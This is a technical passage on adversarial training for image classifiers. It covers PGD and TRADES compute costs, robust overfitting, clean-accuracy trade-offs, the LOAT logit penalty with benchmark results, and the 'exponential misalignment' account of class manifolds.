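Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass. Ten-step adversarial training therefore needs 22 passes per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and five for a gradient penalty. In *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, Yin and Ruan (2024) trained a WideResNet-34-10 on two consumer graphics cards. An epoch took 520 seconds with PGD training and 755 with TRADES, so their 110 epochs took about 16 and 23 hours.

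Adversarial training is fairly insensitive to its settings. An attack with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 works for many networks. TRADES adds the weight β, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69% and 71.31% when Wu and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6. The optimiser mattered far more. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the optimiser usually used for WideResNets, compared with 94.35% with a different one.

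Robust overfitting is a more general problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. Researchers can use simple remedies, such as keeping the best checkpoint or averaging the weights, but leaving them out can lower robust accuracy by several points.

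The alternatives tend to fail more abruptly. One-step training can lose all its robustness within a few hundred batches, and the ImageNet gradient penalty collapsed without smooth activations, an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. Tuning a low-compute method on short PGD runs is also risky, because the settings that score best may be the ones that mask gradients most. Running a strong attack for every setting avoids this but uses some of the compute the method saves.

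### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to adversarial training is that it takes a lot of computation, but once trained, the network classifies an image as quickly as an ordinary one of the same design. Faster methods have also reduced the training time. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM came within three points of weight-averaged PGD training in just over a quarter of the time.

Adversarial training is harder to defend on clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the RobustBench models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points, and the gaps on the other two datasets changed little.

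Newer models lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/2 reaches 95.76%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary WideResNet in RobustBench's list, though that network is much smaller and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tried to recover clean accuracy by leaving the most important pixels unperturbed during training, and they report a gain with robustness largely intact. Switching to a gradient penalty doesn't avoid the loss. On ImageNet, Swin-B lost 6.4 points with the penalty and 7.0 with adversarial training.

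Adversarial training also gives no guarantee of robustness, but the scores of networks trained with it have been stable for years. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes another attack, BETA, that matched AutoAttack without clearly surpassing it. Interval-bound training provides proofs of robustness at 8/255, but its certified accuracy is far below the robust accuracies above.

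Robustness also depends heavily on the perturbations used in training. In the MMA experiments, an adversarially trained network kept 46% accuracy at 8/255 but only 12% at 16/255. Under other kinds of change, adversarially trained networks can do worse than undefended ones. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, RobustBench reports 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Its maintainers say that adversarial training does help on average across common corruptions. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, measures robustness in several norms because a test in one norm can miss a model's worst failures. Training against several norms is possible, but the attack then needs even more computation.

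Researchers may have judged the methods that need less compute with the wrong networks. Most early experiments used ReLUs, which probably made gradient penalties less effective, and early verdicts on other penalties that involve input gradients could be wrong for the same reason. The best reply to this objection is that the gradient penalty performs worse than adversarial training even with smooth activations. There seem to be no similar retests of the cross-Lipschitz penalty or the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues, so those methods may still have been misjudged. Logit squeezing failed under stronger attacks, so the objection doesn't change the verdict on it.

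### Logit penalties inside adversarial training

Researchers still use the ideas behind the methods that need less computation, but as additions to adversarial training. In logit-oriented adversarial training (LOAT), for example, Yin and Ruan add a logit penalty during the first epoch and roughly the last 10 to 25 epochs.

LOAT is based on the distance between the correct logit and the other logits. Experiments on small fully connected networks compared this distance on correctly classified images with the distance on misclassified ones. A larger relative difference between the two went with a bigger loss of clean performance early in training, but a smaller loss late in training. LOAT therefore reduces the difference at the start of training and increases it at the end.

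In practice, the penalty uses probabilities and leaves out the correct class's lead. For K classes, let p_y be the correct class's probability and p̄ the average of the wrong ones. The average squared distance between them splits into two parts:

(1/(K − 1)) Σ (p_k − p_y)² = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (p_k − p̄)² + (p̄ − p_y)²

with both sums running over the wrong classes. LOAT keeps only the first part on the right, which measures how unevenly the network spreads probability over the wrong classes. The lead is in the part it drops. So the method is closer to label smoothing, which also acts on the wrong classes, than to a margin loss. Its full version adds a pairing penalty on the probabilities for clean and attacked images.

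These results are for the full version on a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million artificial images. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight.

| Base method | Clean: without LOAT | Clean: with LOAT | AutoAttack: without LOAT | AutoAttack: with LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 88.87% | 90.67% | 59.44% | 58.74% |
| TRADES with squared error | 88.66% | 89.45% | 58.85% | 59.54% |
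| MART | 88.83% | 90.18% | 57.08% | 58.07% |

LOAT improved clean accuracy every time and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most a point in either direction. It added no more than 14 seconds to epochs of over 12 minutes, so it can recover some clean accuracy with little extra training time, but the attack in the training loop still provides nearly all the robustness. On a ResNet-18 trained without artificial images, adding LOAT to TRADES raised accuracy under FGSM by 4.6 points but lowered it under 20-step PGD by 1.6, so one-step results would have been misleading here too.

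### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of the whole set of images they assign to a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and define it as all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. Most of these images look like noise to a person.

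To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the set's dimension from the covariance of many such samples, with eigenvalues λ:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The dimension d is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of a CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary WideResNet, d was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, d was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, hence the name "exponential misalignment".

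A set that fills nearly all of image space is close to every image, including photographs of other classes. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. The dimension was still around 250 for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. In the few classes where it was lowest, some samples that began as noise became recognisable horses or dogs.

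The correlation may be partly built into the method. If a tiny change to random noise makes a network confident, the samples are still mostly noise and have its high dimension. A robust network requires larger changes, which give the samples more structure. The 0.9 threshold also depends on logit scale, so multiplying the logits by a constant changes the set without moving any decision boundary. In the simplified geometric model that Salvatore and colleagues use, raising the dimension to the maximum cuts the squared distance from a random image to the set from about 500 to about 50. The distance is then still about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change possible at 8/255, so the model alone doesn't explain why standard attacks succeed.

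The evidence linking robustness to human-like vision in general is also weaker than the argument might suggest. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and average alignment with human vision. However, they measured alignment with neural and behavioural benchmarks, which do not measure the dimension of the accepted set.

If Salvatore and colleagues are right, penalties on margins or gradients at the training images are limited in what they can achieve. Such a penalty can keep the logits steady around every photograph while the network still accepts vast numbers of noise images far from any of them. Adversarial training is also local, since it only uses images within its perturbation budget, yet it produces networks with much smaller accepted sets than ordinary training does. A local method can therefore change a network's behaviour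 far from its training images, but so far adversarial training has not brought the dimension of the accepted sets close to that of real photographs.
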